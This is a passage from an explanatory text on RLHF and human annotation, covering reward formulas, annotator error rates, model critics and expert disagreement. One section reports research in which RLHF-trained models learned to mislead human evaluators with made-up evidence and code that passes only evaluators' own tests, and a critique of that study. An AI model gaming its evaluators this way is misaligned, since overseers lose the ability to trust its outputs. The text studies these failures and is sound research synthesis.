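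Sparrow had separate models for preferences and rules. The rule model read a conversation and one rule, then estimated the probability that Sparrow had broken it. To choose among several candidate responses, Glaese and colleagues combined the scores as

$$R = \sigma\big(r_{\text{pref}} - \bar r\big)\left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} q_i\right)^{1/n}$$

Here *r*pref is the preference score, *r̄* is the average preference score, and *q*ᵢ is the estimated probability that the response follows rule *i*. The second factor is the geometric mean of the *n* rule scores.

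Suppose response A's preference score is 0.85 above average and response B's is exactly average, so the first factor is 0.70 for A and 0.50 for B. The only rule forbids medical advice, and the rule model gives A a 30% chance of having followed it and B a 95% chance. A's combined score is 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.21 and B's is 0.50 × 0.95 ≈ 0.48, so B scores higher.

Combining many rules with a geometric mean can hide one serious violation. If there are 23 rules and both responses certainly follow all but the medical one, the geometric mean is 0.95 for A and almost 1 for B, and the combined scores are 0.66 and 0.50. A now wins despite probably breaking the medical rule. It would lose only if its chance of having followed that rule were less than about 1 in 2,500.

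For reinforcement learning, the researchers averaged the rule scores and added them to the preference score, after rescaling each to a comparable range. Training on preferences alone had made Sparrow's responses more popular but had also led it to break more rules. Adding the rule scores reduced the violations. When people tried to make the final system break a particular rule, it did so in 8% of conversations.

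However, it did not improve on the rule against medical advice. Glaese and colleagues suggest this was because Sparrow often found convincing web pages to support its medical answers, and because they had collected less data for this rule. Many of the annotators who supplied preferences had also never worked on the rules, so they may have chosen rule-breaking responses without realizing it.

### A reward for each sentence

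Wu and colleagues trained a separate reward model for each of three groups of errors. One checks each sentence for incorrect or unverifiable facts. Another checks each sub-sentence, meaning a stretch of text between commas or semicolons, for irrelevance, repetition or incoherence. A third scores the whole response for completeness. The policy's reward at token *t* is

$$r_t = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{j=1}^{L_k} \mathbb{1}\big(t = T_j^k\big)\, w_k\, R_k(x,y,j) \;-\; \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{init}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

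Here *k* is the error group and *j* is one of the *L*ₖ segments that its reward model scores. The indicator 𝟙 is 1 when token *t* is the last token of that segment, *T*ⱼᵏ, and 0 otherwise, so each reward is given at the end of its segment. *R*ₖ is +1 for a segment without an error and −1 for one with an error, except that the completeness reward can take any value. The weight on the error group is *w*ₖ. The last term is the KL penalty, now applied to each token *a*ₜ given the text before it, *s*ₜ.

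The researchers used weights of 0.5 for facts and 0.3 each for relevance and completeness. The table applies these weights to responses A, B and E, without the KL penalty. It assumes that the reward models score only A's claim about the interaction as false, and only "Good news!" and "I hope your back feels better soon" as irrelevant. The completeness scores, −1 for A and +1 for the others, are invented.

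| | A (fluent and false) | B (curt and true) | E (A corrected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts, 0.5 per sentence | 4 right, 1 wrong: +1.5 | 2 right: +1.0 | 3 right: +1.5 |
| Relevance, 0.3 per sub-sentence | 7 right, 2 wrong: +1.5 | 2 right: +0.6 | 4 right, 1 wrong: +0.9 |
| Completeness, weight 0.3 | −0.3 | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| Total | 2.7 | 1.9 | 2.7 |

The false answer scores higher than B and ties with its own corrected version. It has more sentences, and each true one adds points. Even the false sentence adds a net 0.1, because it loses 0.5 for being false but gains 0.3 for each of its two relevant parts. This could happen in practice because annotators had instructions to ignore accuracy when judging relevance.

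The placement of the penalty matters as well as the total reward, because the penalty comes right at the end of the false sentence. If the policy replaced only that sentence with an equally long true one, it would gain a full point, which is a more direct signal than one score for the whole response. But it could also gain reward by adding true, relevant sentences elsewhere. When the researchers removed the relevance reward, responses grew from about 102 tokens to 179 and copied large amounts of text from the passages.

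The method helped overall. On 200 test questions, annotators found fewer factual errors in the new policy's responses than in those of a policy trained on ordinary comparisons from the same group of annotators. They preferred the new policy's response 30.5% of the time and the other policy's 24.5% of the time, and rated the rest as ties.

The reward model for facts was only moderately accurate. It classified 77.8% of sentences correctly, while a model that never flagged anything would have been correct on 68% of the sentences in the training data. Its mistakes often involved sentences that paraphrased the source, so it may encourage a policy to copy the source instead.

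### Correcting the marked words

In *RLHF-V*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023) had annotators replace each false segment with a correct one instead of only flagging it. Their model described images and answered questions about them, so the annotators could check most claims by looking at the picture. They corrected about 1,400 responses, which averaged 64 words and 2.65 corrected segments. Objects that weren't in the picture or were misidentified made up 41% of the corrections.

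The original and corrected responses form a pair for DPO, like any other rewrite. Because the researchers knew which words had changed, they could also give those words more weight. In place of a response's ordinary log probability, they used

$$\frac{1}{N}\left[\sum_{i \in u}\log p(y_i \mid x, y_{<i}) + \gamma\sum_{i \in c}\log p(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})\right], \qquad N = |u| + \gamma|c|$$

Here *u* is the set of unchanged tokens, *c* is the set of corrected ones, and |*u*| and |*c*| are their sizes. The researchers set γ to 5. If 10 of a response's 100 tokens are corrected, those 10 get 50/140, or 36%, of the total weight instead of 10%.

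After training, the share of responses with made-up objects fell from 33.6% to 21.9%, the 34.8% relative reduction that the researchers highlight. The share with any kind of hallucination fell by a smaller proportion, from 74.7% to 55.5%.

Only part of that improvement came from the corrections. Training only on VQAv2, an existing set of questions about images with human answers, lowered the share of responses with any hallucination to 65.1%, about half of the total drop. Ordinary DPO on the corrected pairs lowered it to 57.5%, so the extra weight accounts for the last 2 points, or three of the 146 test responses.

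### Turning flags into pairs

Researchers can also use flags to choose between two responses. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) do this with a fixed order of priorities. Four models answered 100 expert-written questions about criminal law in Victoria, Australia, using passages supplied with each question. In half the cases, the researchers had removed the passage containing the answer. A fifth model labeled all 2,400 responses.

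If the passages contain the answer, the order of priorities is:

1. A response that attempts an answer beats one that declines.
2. If both attempt one, the response more faithful to the passages wins.
3. If they are equally faithful, a correct conclusion beats an incorrect one.
4. If they still tie, a complete answer beats an incomplete one.

If the passages don't contain the answer, a response that says so beats any attempt. The researchers discard the remaining ties.

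Suppose the passages include the lisinopril label. Response A contradicts the label and response B agrees with it, so B wins on faithfulness, and A's warmth and extra advice don't count. The corrected response E also beats A, although the two tied when their sentence rewards were added up. With a fixed order, no number of good sentences can make up for lower faithfulness.

The order can also reward a falsehood. Suppose response F reads, "I can't tell from these sources, so please ask a pharmacist." The label does contain the answer, so A beats F because it attempts an answer, and nobody compares their accuracy. A developer more worried about harmful errors could check for contradictions first.

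Whether a response attempted an answer decided 957 of the 1,220 pairs that remained after the researchers discarded ties. Faithfulness decided 169, correctness 56 and completeness 38.

The priorities determine the winner, but the reward model can also learn from other differences between the responses, such as length. When declining was right, the winners averaged 12 tokens and the losers 104. When attempting an answer was right, the winners were far longer than the refusals they beat. Training on these pairs raised one 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy only from 59.3% to 61.9%. When the researchers rewrote refusals and other losing responses to make the lengths more similar, accuracy reached 81.8%.

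Some of that gain may come from the model recognizing the rewritten refusals, since the test pairs appear to include them too. Faithfulness decided the preferred answer in only 24 of the 280 test pairs, so the result is weak evidence about whether the model learned to detect unfaithful answers.

### Saying less, and flags on true statements

A policy can avoid flags by making fewer claims. Suppose a true sentence earns *g* points, a false one costs *c*, and silence earns nothing. If a claim has a probability *p* of being true, stating it pays on average when

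$$p\,g - (1-p)\,c > 0, \qquad\text{or}\qquad p > \frac{c}{c+g}$$

With equal rewards and penalties, as in Wu and colleagues' factual reward, the threshold is 50%. To make the policy stay silent unless it is 90% sure, the developer has to set the penalty at nine times the reward. If the developer only subtracts points for flags, the reward *g* is zero, and the policy should stay silent unless it is certain. Other rewards also shift the threshold, and the 0.3 points for one relevant sub-sentence would lower it from 50% to 20%.

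Glaese and colleagues note that a model that always replies "I can't answer that" is harmless but not very useful, so they measured how often people preferred Sparrow's responses as well as how often it broke rules. Menick and colleagues handled refusals after training, by having GopherCite reply "I don't know" whenever the reward model's score fell below a threshold. Declining 30% of questions raised the share of supported and plausible answers from 80% to more than 90% on short factual questions, and from 67% to more than 80% on questions that called for explanations. The developer can set this threshold directly rather than relying on training to produce the right amount of caution.

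Shorter responses can be less accurate. When Wu and colleagues raised the weight on relevance from 0.3 to 0.4, average length fell from 99 tokens to 75, and the share of sentences that their reward model classified as free of factual errors fell from 82% to 76%. They suggest that the policy was relying less on the passages and answering more directly.

Training on flags can also penalize true statements. Wu and colleagues' annotators distinguished contradicted facts from unverifiable ones, but the researchers combined the two categories for training. A true sentence that the passages didn't support therefore counted the same as a false one. A developer who kept the labels separate could give unverifiable sentences a smaller penalty, or train the policy to say that it has no source.

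Some true claims are hard to support with a quote. Menick and colleagues give the example that no US president was an AI researcher, which would take a list of every president's occupations to prove. The claim that two drugs have no known interaction can be just as hard to support. It is false for ibuprofen and lisinopril, but a strict annotator might also flag it for a pair that really is safe, because no page says so.

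Omissions are even harder to mark, since a missing warning leaves nothing in the response to mark. Wu and colleagues had annotators mark the missing information in the source passages instead, and found that 75% of responses lacked something. To compare completeness, the researchers checked how much of the information in a corrected version each response covered. Annotators can mark a missing fact only if the passages contain it. An annotator who had a page on ibuprofen's side effects but not the lisinopril label would have no warning to mark.

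### Models that check claims

Checking every sentence against a source takes time, so developers have tried to use models for it. In 2023, Yu and colleagues found that GPT-4 couldn't reliably detect hallucinations on one of their image tests because the text descriptions it was given were incomplete, so they had people do it instead.

The legal study used models for all its labels. The researchers repeated the labeling with three more models to see whether the choice of judge mattered. The table shows agreement among the four models.

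| What the models judged | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the response attempted an answer | 99.9% | 0.998 |
| Faithfulness to the passages | 84.3% | 0.379 |
| Correctness | 94.2% | 0.771 |
| Completeness | 91.5% | 0.722 |

Faithfulness is the closest of these to a human flag for an unsupported claim, and the models agreed on it least. The kappa is low partly because the models found 86% of attempted answers fully supported, and so would have agreed about 75% of the time by chance.

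Franzone and colleagues emphasize that 91.7% of their pairs kept the same winner when they used the other models' labels, and that only 1.2% reversed. But most pairs depended on whether a response had attempted an answer, and the models' labels almost never differed on that. Judging by the paper's figures, only about 62% of the 263 pairs decided by faithfulness, correctness or completeness kept the same winner. Most of the others probably became ties.

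Agreement also can't show that the models were right, since they may share the same mistakes. Legal experts wrote the questions and reference answers, but none checked the labels, and the researchers list this as a limitation.

The study also tested reward models on ContextualJudgeBench, a set of comparisons between answers based on supplied documents. When the documents didn't contain the answer, Skywork-Reward-8B, an existing reward model, preferred the response that said so in only 2% of comparisons. Training on the legal pairs and on similar pairs from the benchmark raised the score of another model, Ministral-8B, from 30% to 78% on this task.

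Training improved Ministral-8B's judgment of when to decline far more than its ability to spot unsupported claims. Its accuracy at picking the more faithful answer rose from 74% to 80% on question answering, a difference of about three comparisons, and stayed at 56.8% on summaries.

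## Why annotators miss well-written errors, and what helps them

An annotator can flag, correct or vote against a false statement only after noticing it. Response A in the ibuprofen example is 58 words long and takes about 15 seconds to read. It makes four claims worth checking: that the two drugs don't interact, how each one works, and that food protects the stomach. At two minutes per claim, checking them all takes eight minutes, about 30 times as long as reading the response.

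The text doesn't show which claim is false. Replacing "no" with "a" would make "There is no known interaction" true without changing the grammar or tone. An annotator who has never heard of the interaction sees nothing wrong with A and has to judge it by other signs. A confident tone is an easy one to use, because people who sound sure often know their subject, but language models can sound just as sure when they are wrong. Project Lily's annotators, who flag obvious mistakes but don't otherwise grade accuracy, would probably let A pass.

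### How tone changes what annotators report

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had crowdworkers mark errors in model-written summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, and had others rate overall quality. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality rating most, and factual errors lowered it much less. Annotators also agreed less about factual errors (0.64 on a chance-corrected measure) than about refusals (0.94), which are easy to see.

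The researchers sometimes showed annotators a response written for a different prompt. These responses were irrelevant but no less accurate, and the researchers had told annotators to judge facts regardless of the prompt. Annotators still marked more factual errors in them. The researchers suspect that a quick overall impression affected annotators' other judgments. If so, a good first impression could lead annotators to miss errors.

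In a second experiment, the researchers gave the models hidden instructions to sound unsure or authoritative, or to use simple or complex language. Annotators were supposed to check facts on Google or Wikipedia. The researchers then carefully checked a sample of the responses themselves. The table shows the share of responses in which the annotators and the researchers each found a factual error, leaving out refusals.

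| Style of response | Crowd annotators | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Unsure | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

The crowd found the fewest errors in the authoritative responses, although the researchers found about twice as many errors there as in the unsure ones. Even if every error the crowd reported was real, it caught at most about 9% of the errors in authoritative responses, 21% in ordinary ones and 57% in unsure ones. Complex language made little difference to the crowd.

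These percentages are rough because the researchers checked only about 60 responses in each style and knew what they were testing. The unsure responses were also shorter, so they contained fewer claims that could be wrong. But the gap between the two groups is large in every row, and pay may help explain it. Annotators earned 60 pence per pair and typically more than £13 an hour, which implies that they usually spent less than three minutes checking each pair for seven kinds of error.

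More assertive responses were also rated higher for quality, with a correlation of 0.68. Better responses may tend to be more assertive, so this doesn't show that tone raised the ratings.

### How many errors annotators need to catch

A simple model shows when missed errors reverse a preference. Suppose annotators who notice the error in response A always choose B, and those who miss it choose A with probability *q*. If a share *d* of annotators notice it, then

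$$P(A \succ B) = (1-d)\,q, \qquad\text{and B wins most votes only if}\qquad d > 1-\frac{1}{2q}$$

If *q* is 0.8, more than 37.5% of annotators have to notice the error for B to win most of the votes. At the 21% detection rate for the ordinary responses, A would win 63% of the votes, and a reward model that fit them would score A about 0.54 above B. At a 57% detection rate, A would win only 34%. An aid therefore doesn't have to make every annotator notice the error, but raising detection from 10% to 30% would still leave A ahead.

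### Training a model on what convinces people

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether RLHF training makes errors harder to catch. They used two tasks with known answers. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Annotators could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other, a model wrote a program, and annotators had ten minutes to judge it and could run it on their own tests. The 35 readers and 10 programmers had relevant experience and earned more for correct decisions.

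The researchers trained 7-billion-parameter models with PPO. For the questions, they tried one reward model trained on judgments of similar arguments and another trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing chatbots. For the programs, they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests, because annotators wrote only 2.4 simple tests per program on average.

The table compares annotators' judgments before and after this training. Wrong answers accepted counts only items that both versions of the model got wrong.

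| | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, Chatbot Arena reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval (percentage points) | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Annotators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Actual correctness barely changed. With the task-specific reward, annotators did worse than if they had tossed a coin.

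Annotators tried at least as hard when judging the trained models. They used the full three minutes on questions both before and after the models were trained, and on programs they spent slightly longer after training (558 seconds on average, up from 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Training had made the models better at defending wrong answers. Their answers contained more convincing made-up evidence and supported one conclusion, while the starting model's answers sometimes supported both. In one programming example, annotators spotted the error in the starting model's clearly organized program, which passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests. They accepted the trained model's tangled program, which passed only 26.8%, because it passed every test they wrote.

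When judging answers to questions, annotators also accepted more wrong ones with complete confidence. Discarding weak preferences, as Anthropic did with its 2022 data, would therefore leave many of these mistakes in the dataset.

### Was the training realistic?

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that flaws in the training setup caused much of this effect. They found that the code cut each passage to about 480 tokens when training the policy, and GPT-4o judged that 86–88% of the questions could not be answered from what was left. The reward model did not receive the passage. Since the policy usually couldn't work out the right answer and the reward model couldn't recognize it, training could only reward persuasive arguments.

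Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the Chatbot Arena reward, but gave both models enough of the passage, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. When they cut the passage again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why the original policy couldn't improve, but the older model or the lack of reasoning probably contributed to its decline.

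The critics had the computing budget to retest only one of the three setups, and they didn't repeat the human study. In the programming setup, they found that about a third of the prompts had been cut short and that a length limit may have encouraged dense code. But in a longer version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, they write that they would be "somewhat surprised" if these problems explained most of the effect in that setup.

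In that version, the original researchers reply that many companies can't afford to train on long texts. They say they withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check long sources. Chandna and colleagues object that the original paper mentions neither choice.

The dispute over whether ordinary training produces such misleading responses doesn't change the finding that people with the passage in front of them accepted about two-thirds of the wrong answers. The missing passage is also less artificial than it sounds, because a reward model scoring the ibuprofen responses doesn't have a drug label either. But it may have learned about the interaction during pretraining, whereas it couldn't have learned the answer to a question about a passage it had never been given.

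### Showing sources beside the answer

The obvious remedy is to show annotators the evidence. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity*, using 1,918 sentences from Gemini's responses. They built a model to search the web, select quotes, explain its reasoning and judge whether each sentence was accurate. The model was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 80.6% for the majority vote of unaided annotators.

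Annotators were more accurate than the model on the 280 sentences where it was least confident (71.3% versus 60.5%). Letting them decide those sentences and the model decide the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. Of ten ways tested to help annotators with the difficult sentences, showing only search results and quotes worked best and raised overall accuracy to 91.3%. This evidence made annotators more accurate when the model's judgment was right, without making them less accurate when it was wrong.

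Showing annotators the model's verdict, explanation and confidence led them to trust the model too much. Showing only evidence helped at first, but the benefit disappeared as annotators gained practice. By then, help that steered them more strongly toward an answer made them less accurate. A developer who tests an aid only on new annotators could therefore keep using it after it has stopped working.

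Evidence can mislead annotators when a model picks it to support its own answer, as GopherCite did when it quoted Red Bull's slogan. Wen and colleagues found that selective quotes misled annotators even when they could read the full passage. In the ibuprofen example, a page about taking the drug with food would make response A look well sourced. Jain and colleagues instead used a separate model trained to look for reputable sources.

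### Giving annotators more time

More time helps only if annotators have a way to use it. An annotator who rereads response A for ten more minutes will learn nothing about the interaction without also checking a drug label. Groups of three to five people with no time limit produced the correct answers to Wen and colleagues' reading questions. This suggests that the annotators' three-minute limit was part of the problem, but the researchers didn't test other limits.

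Results for code are less encouraging. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI had annotators review programs with deliberately inserted bugs. The annotators had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code and look things up, and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each program. They still caught far fewer bugs than language models did. The researchers thought the main reason was that the annotators wrote fewer comments. They also pointed to gaps in the annotators' knowledge, for example of particular Python libraries, and to the difficulty of the bugs.

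### Critiques written by a model

McAleese and colleagues trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to help annotators find such errors by writing critiques. Annotators inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and described each one, then ranked critiques of the altered code. Because they knew where the bug was, they could tell whether a critique had found it. The researchers used these rankings to train CriticGPT with RLHF.

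On code with bugs ChatGPT had made itself, annotators preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. But both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT reported nonexistent bugs and trivial problems much more often than people did. Longer critiques identified more real bugs but also contained more false claims. The researchers could adjust this tradeoff but didn't know which setting would produce the best training labels.

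They also gave annotators CriticGPT's critique as a draft to edit. Annotators often deleted comments but less often added their own, so the edited critiques contained fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT's but were no more thorough. They were still more thorough than the critiques people wrote alone.

CriticGPT also found faults outside code. The researchers ran it on ChatGPT training data that one annotator had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, they asked people to review the response with the critique. In 24% of these cases, reviewers said the problem substantially lowered the rating. Without critiques, a second annotator gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" responses. The comparison exaggerates the benefit, because the 24% covers only responses that CriticGPT had criticized. Some reviewers may also have believed faults that CriticGPT invented.

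False alarms become a bigger problem as the responses improve. Suppose a critic flags 80% of faulty responses and 15% of sound ones. If 20 of 100 responses are faulty, it correctly flags 16 and wrongly flags 12, so 57% of the responses it flags are faulty. If only 5 are faulty, it correctly flags 4 and wrongly flags about 14, so only 22% are faulty. An annotator who trusts the critic would then mark down more sound responses than faulty ones.

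A shared critic can also give many annotators the same false belief. Voting can cancel out some unrelated mistakes, but if every annotator accepts a fault the critic invented, the reward model learns it as a clear preference. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that new, consistent biases could make RLHF worse. The best test would be to train one policy on labels made with critiques and another on labels made without them, but they considered this too expensive.

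### People checking newer models

An aid helps most when people can correct the model's mistakes, which gets harder as models improve. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 420 people with GPT-5-mini on 1,886 items about knowledge, facts, long texts and deception. When one dataset that was too easy for the model was excluded, the model was right 68.9% of the time and the majority answer among people was right 49.9% of the time. People were right and the model wrong in only 8.9% of cases.

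Sending the model's least certain answers to people had helped Jain and colleagues, but here it raised accuracy only to 69.3%. GPT-5-mini was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right, so its confidence was a poor indicator of which answers people should check.

Xu and colleagues also showed people the model's two most likely answers, with explanations, on the items where it was least confident. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, which beat the model's 37.7% by less than one question on the 122-question test set. The aid mostly helped people accept good answers rather than reject bad ones. It raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the model was right, but by only 5.3 points when it was wrong, a gain too small to distinguish from chance.

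Splitting a question into smaller parts, and asking people about the parts the model was unsure of, worked better on some tasks. Accuracy rose by 25 points on questions about long texts and 10 points on factual questions that required searching, but it didn't rise on detecting deception. The researchers suggest this was because the parts covered what a conversation was about, not whether the AI was being deceptive. Splitting the ibuprofen question could similarly miss the interaction, if people were asked only how each drug works and answered both parts correctly.

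Even experts often miss errors in a model's judgments. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos after researchers had deliberately made some of the ratings wrong. The experts caught 29% of the two-point errors and 55% of the four-point errors.

The results were better in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), a study of court cases in which the defendant hasn't responded. Reviewers working with an AI assistant caught most of its mistakes and generally did better than people or the assistant alone. They accepted some wrong recommendations, but gained more by accepting correct ones. The reviewers checked one legal requirement at a time, which may have made the assistant's errors easier to find than a false sentence in a friendly paragraph.

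## Domain knowledge and the lack of a single correct label

An annotator who reads the lisinopril label can work out which ibuprofen response is right. For many other prompts, the annotator can't look up the answer, because the better response depends on who is asking or on what the annotator thinks matters most. The dataset records both kinds of case in the same way, as a prompt with a winner and a loser.

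### Three reasons for a missing answer key

In the ibuprofen pair, response A denies that the two drugs interact, and response B warns that they do. The correct answer is settled, but most annotators don't know it. When annotators disagree about this pair, some of them are wrong, and a developer can correct the label by asking a pharmacist.

Other disagreements arise because different users need different answers. Suppose the prompt is "Explain compound interest." One response follows $100 through three years in a savings account, while another gives the formula and derives the result for continuous compounding. The savings example suits a 13-year-old, and the derivation suits an engineering student. A finance professor could confirm that both are accurate but would need more information from the user to know which one to prefer.

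People can also agree about the facts and the user but weigh values differently. Suppose a user writes, "My father is 84 and has started hitting the curb when he parks. Should I hide his car keys?" One response says yes, because he could kill somebody. The other says to talk to him and arrange a driving test, because the decision is still his. Two geriatricians could read his whole medical file and still prefer different responses. The developer has to decide whose priorities the model should follow, or whether it should present both.

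Real prompts often combine these problems. Annotators who all know about the drug interaction could still disagree over how much detail a worried user wants.

### Judging outside one's field

Developers can let annotators skip subjects they don't know, as OpenAI generally did for InstructGPT. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* relays a TechCrunch report, based on internal guidance, about a similar rule at Google. According to the report, contractors at the outsourcing firm GlobalLogic could skip prompts that required expertise they lacked, in coding or math for example, until December 2024, when Google told them to stop skipping such prompts, rate the parts they understood and note that they didn't know the subject.

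Google replied that the ratings also cover style and format, and that they help measure its systems but don't directly affect its algorithms. That defense is reasonable if each quality gets its own label. An annotator who knows nothing about blood pressure drugs can still tell that response A is friendly. But if that annotator has to choose one overall winner, friendliness may decide the comparison, and the record will look like a judgment of the medical advice. The note helps only if somebody acts on it, for example by leaving the accuracy rating blank.

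When labelers skip prompts, the subjects that most need expert labels may disappear from the data unless the developer has hired somebody better qualified to label them. One contractor had assumed that skipped prompts went to such a person.

The problem predates Gemini. OSNews' *Google's AI chatbot is trained by humans who say they're overworked* quotes a Bloomberg report on contractors who evaluated answers from Bard, Gemini's predecessor. They had no specific expertise in the topics, which included medication doses and state laws, and sometimes had only three minutes for each answer.

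Goreja (2025), summarizing a WIRED investigation for Business Standard, reports that Google began building a team of "super raters" in 2023. These raters had advanced degrees in particular fields and included writers and teachers. More than 200 contractors who worked on Google's AI products lost their jobs without warning in 2025. Half a dozen former GlobalLogic workers told The Christian Science Monitor that they had not been treated as respected professionals.

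An advanced degree helps with the ibuprofen question only if it is in a relevant subject. A novelist with a master's degree may be an excellent judge of short stories but know no more about lisinopril than a crowdworker.

### What changes with the annotator pool

MultiPref is a public preference dataset of 10,461 comparisons of responses from six models. Two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each comparison on a five-point scale, so the two annotator pools can be compared on the same items. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) found that the two experts on an item disagreed 50.1% of the time, although MultiPref's creators had assumed that annotators within a pool didn't vary.

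Jha's main analysis covers the 2,885 comparisons on which the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers did too, since two people who disagree have no majority. The experts' label differed from the crowdworkers' on 23.6% of these comparisons. The two groups chose opposite winners on 9.2% of the 2,885, or about 265 comparisons. In the other disagreements, one group called a tie and the other chose a winner.

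Jha considers 9.2% a minimum because annotators tend to be unanimous on easier items. Across all 10,461 comparisons, the pools chose opposite winners in 2.5% to 29.8% of cases, depending on how splits within a pool are settled. In MT-Bench, another set of human judgments, the benchmark's authors and recruited experts chose opposite winners on 8.5% of the 246 items on which each group was unanimous.

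These reversals don't prove that experts judge differently from crowdworkers. Suppose every annotator in both pools has an 80% chance of choosing response A. Two annotators from one pool will both choose A 64% of the time and both choose B 4% of the time. Among items on which both pools are unanimous, they will then name opposite winners

$$\frac{2 \times 0.64 \times 0.04}{(0.64+0.04)^2} \approx 11\%$$

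of the time, although the pools are identical. Some of the 9.2% could therefore come from ordinary variation between individuals. To separate the two explanations, a researcher could check whether annotators agree more within each pool than across pools.

Jha also ranked the six models by win rate using each pool's labels and got the same order. That was partly luck, because switching pools changed the models' win rates by between −2.1 and +2.8 percentage points, and four of the five gaps between neighboring models were smaller than 3 points. The closest two models were 0.8 points apart and had a 38% chance of swapping ranks. Jha estimates that if ten models were spread evenly over the same range, there would be an 86% chance that changing the pool would change at least one model's rank.

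A ranking of models can stay the same while individual labels change, because it averages over many comparisons. Suppose a new pool of annotators reverses nine of a model's 100 comparisons, five in its favor and four against it. The model's win rate changes by one point. But a reward model trained on these comparisons learns from each pair, so nine of its training examples now push the scores in the opposite direction.

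Some of those pushes will cancel out if the reversals are random, because the reward model learns what many similar pairs have in common. They won't cancel out if crowdworkers consistently prefer friendly responses and experts consistently prefer careful ones. Jha conjectures that the choice of annotator pool affects reward models but didn't train any to test this.

Jha tested three language models as judges. They agreed with the crowdworkers' majority more often than with the experts' majority, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. This suggests that the two groups differ in some consistent way, though the cause is unknown. It also means that a figure such as "our judge agrees with people 80% of the time" depends partly on which people the developer hired.

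### What annotators disagree about

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for the reasons behind such disagreements. They used MultiPref and HelpSteer2, an earlier Nvidia dataset in which three to five annotators scored each response from 1 to 5. They counted a pair as diverging if annotators preferred different responses and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. This was true of 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

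The researchers read samples of these pairs and assigned each one or more causes. The table shows how common some of the causes were.

| Cause of the disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| A prompt with more than one valid reading | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
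| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

Most of these causes are like the compound interest example, where either response could be best for somebody. Zhang and colleagues conclude that individual preferences explain more of the disagreement than annotators' mistakes do.

However, they inferred the causes from the responses instead of asking the annotators, and could count an error only if they noticed it. Someone who didn't know about the drug interaction could easily attribute a disagreement over responses A and B to length, since A is much longer. The true share of disagreements that involve errors may therefore be higher.

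Reward models trained on this data often scored pairs that divided annotators as if the annotators had agreed. One model, trained to predict HelpSteer2's combined 1-to-5 scores, scored the two responses an average of 1.57 points apart when annotators agreed on a winner and 0.86 apart when most called a tie. When annotators strongly preferred opposite responses, the average gap was 1.34, closer to the gap for agreement than for a tie.

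A policy trained on such scores would learn to satisfy one group of users. If slightly more annotators liked the savings example, the policy could give it to everyone who asks about compound interest, including the engineering student.

Automatic evaluations can have the same problem. Zhang and colleagues studied prompts in WildBench, a benchmark scored by a language model, on which people were likely to disagree. In six cases, the prompt was unclear and one of the tested models asked for clarification. That response lost in five of the six, although asking may have been the most sensible response.

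### When the annotators are psychiatrists

Experts with the same qualification can disagree about what a good response looks like. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three certified psychiatrists rated 360 responses from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 to invented messages about mental health. After a 90-minute session to practice and discuss the scales, each psychiatrist independently scored every response from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, without knowing which model had written it.

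The researchers measured reliability with the intraclass correlation (ICC), which estimates how much of the variation in ratings comes from differences between the responses rather than from the raters or random error. Values below 0.40 usually count as poor. The ICCs for the eight qualities ranged from 0.087 to 0.295.

| Quality | ICC for one psychiatrist | ICC for the average of three |
|---|---|---|
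| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 0.223 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 0.366 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 0.406 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.434 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | 0.435 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.507 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 0.274 | 0.532 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 |

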